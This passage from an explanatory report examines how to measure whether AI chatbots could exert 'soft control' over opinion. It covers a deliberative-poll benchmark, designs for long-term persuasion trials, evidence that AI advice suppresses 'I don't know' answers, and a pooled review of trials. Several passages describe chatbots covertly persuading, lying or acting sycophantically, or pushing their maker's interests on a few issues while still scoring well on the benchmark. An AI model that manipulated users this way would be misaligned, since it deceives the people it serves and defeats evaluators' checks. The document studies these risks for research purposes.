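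The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of people said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same way as in the deliberative polls. Chance alone would produce a match this strong about 2 times in 100 for the political proposals and once in 100 for the proposals about chatbots. The control group showed no such match. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though people rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of quality.

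These results show that the two sets of shifts are related, but not that they are close. People's answers on the political proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That figure counts movement in either direction, including ordinary inconsistency.

The chatbot conversations also left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican almost unchanged, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points. The spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not reliably more than in the control group. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that someone talking with a chatbot doesn't have to face another person who disagrees.

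Deliberative polls are a reasonable standard because they give people information, time and contact with opposing views without fixing the answer in advance. But a chatbot that told lies about ranked-choice voting would score just as well as an honest one if the lies moved people in the same direction. A chatbot with better information than the briefing materials might score worse because that information led people to different conclusions. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that similar shifts in opinion can have different causes, and advises against training models to match the polls. The standard also goes out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All the data are American, and the standard's idea of legitimate influence comes from Western liberal democracy.

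The score's main weakness as a measure of soft control is that it combines many proposals. A company's chatbot could match deliberation on 60 of them, push the company's interests on the other five, and still score well overall. Hewitt and his co-authors recommend examining large disagreements one by one, especially where the shift would benefit the model's maker. Their list includes proposals where this could happen, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. The benchmark seems more useful for finding such cases than for certifying that a chatbot's influence is legitimate.

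### Measuring what control would involve

Eight weeks is a long trial in this field, but people may use the same assistant for decades. In a trial lasting years, people in the control group could also use chatbots, a problem that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) considers likely in online studies. Researchers could get around this by randomising who is offered an assistant rather than who uses one. Suppose they give 10,000 of 20,000 people a free subscription to an assistant with a known slant. Three years later, 60 per cent of them use it daily, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If the two groups' average opinions differ by 0.8 points, the implied effect on people who use the assistant because of the offer is 0.8 divided by the 0.4 difference in daily use, or 2 points. Chance would typically produce a gap of about a third of a point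 between groups this large, so the trial could just detect the effect.

Most trials also measure opinion on only one issue, while an operator might want to shift a whole outlook. Researchers could measure such a shift by choosing 25 questions, fixing the operator's preferred side on each in advance, and averaging the answers. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of 0.2, the average varies about half as much from person to person as a single answer does. Persuasion that moved every answer by 0.03 standard deviations would then move the average by about 0.06 of its own standard deviation, which is easier to detect.

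The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, covert persuasion moved opponents of basic income 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters 0.022 away from it. Across the population, these shifts would partly cancel out. A study of control should report both the net movement towards one side and the spread of opinion. If the average moves and the spread shrinks, people are converging on the operator's view.

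Dependence on a single source is easiest to see when that source becomes unavailable. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, partly because people found ways around the block. A similar study could test whether people who regularly get news from a chatbot turn to newspapers and friends during an outage or go without news. People who still use other sources are harder to control, even if they like their chatbot a lot.

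An operator might gain most from the questions that people stop asking, and no persuasion trial records those. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with AI available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent.

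The fall in accuracy comes from the choice of questions, so it doesn't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use. People also became less likely to admit they didn't know, which is more relevant because people who think they have the answer have little reason to keep looking. This happened even when they hadn't requested the advice. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored some caution, but not all of it.

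These experiments recorded whether people answered, but not what they went on to ask. To measure that, researchers could have long-term users of different assistants list what they would want to know before voting on, say, a new reservoir, and then compare the lists. If users of one assistant rarely asked who would pay, that would suggest the assistant had been leaving that question out. Researchers would still need to assign people to assistants at random to show that the assistant was the cause.

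Most trials also leave out rival persuaders. Rogiers and colleagues note that most experiments expose each participant to only one type of persuasion. Outside the laboratory, someone may hear a chatbot's case on Monday and a colleague's reply on Thursday. In 2010 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that people who heard competing messages weeks apart often gave more weight to the latest one. If the same is true of chatbots, an assistant that people consult every day has an advantage, because it will often be the last source they consult before a decision. Researchers could test this by giving each participant two chatbots with opposite aims and randomising their order and the time between them.

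### Pooling the trials

In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, which pools randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. It is a living systematic review, meaning researchers search for every study that meets set criteria and update the results as new studies appear. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, about 13 times the effect of the covert persuasion they tested.

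A regularly updated average of trial results is useful in a field where single striking figures spread easily. But pooling trials only makes the estimate more precise. If they all measured answers shortly after a conversation the researchers had arranged, the average has the same limits as each trial.

The review's choice of topic also leaves out much of what matters for control. A belief can be accurate only if there is a right answer, so the review suits claims about vaccines or faked moon landings, but not opinions on whether to raise the minimum wage or which candidate to support. Those opinions are the ones a party or government would most want to steer. Measuring accuracy also doesn't show whether people vote, sign petitions or come to rely on a single source.

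An operator who steers people with carefully chosen true statements could even make their beliefs more accurate, and a review of belief accuracy would show that as an improvement.
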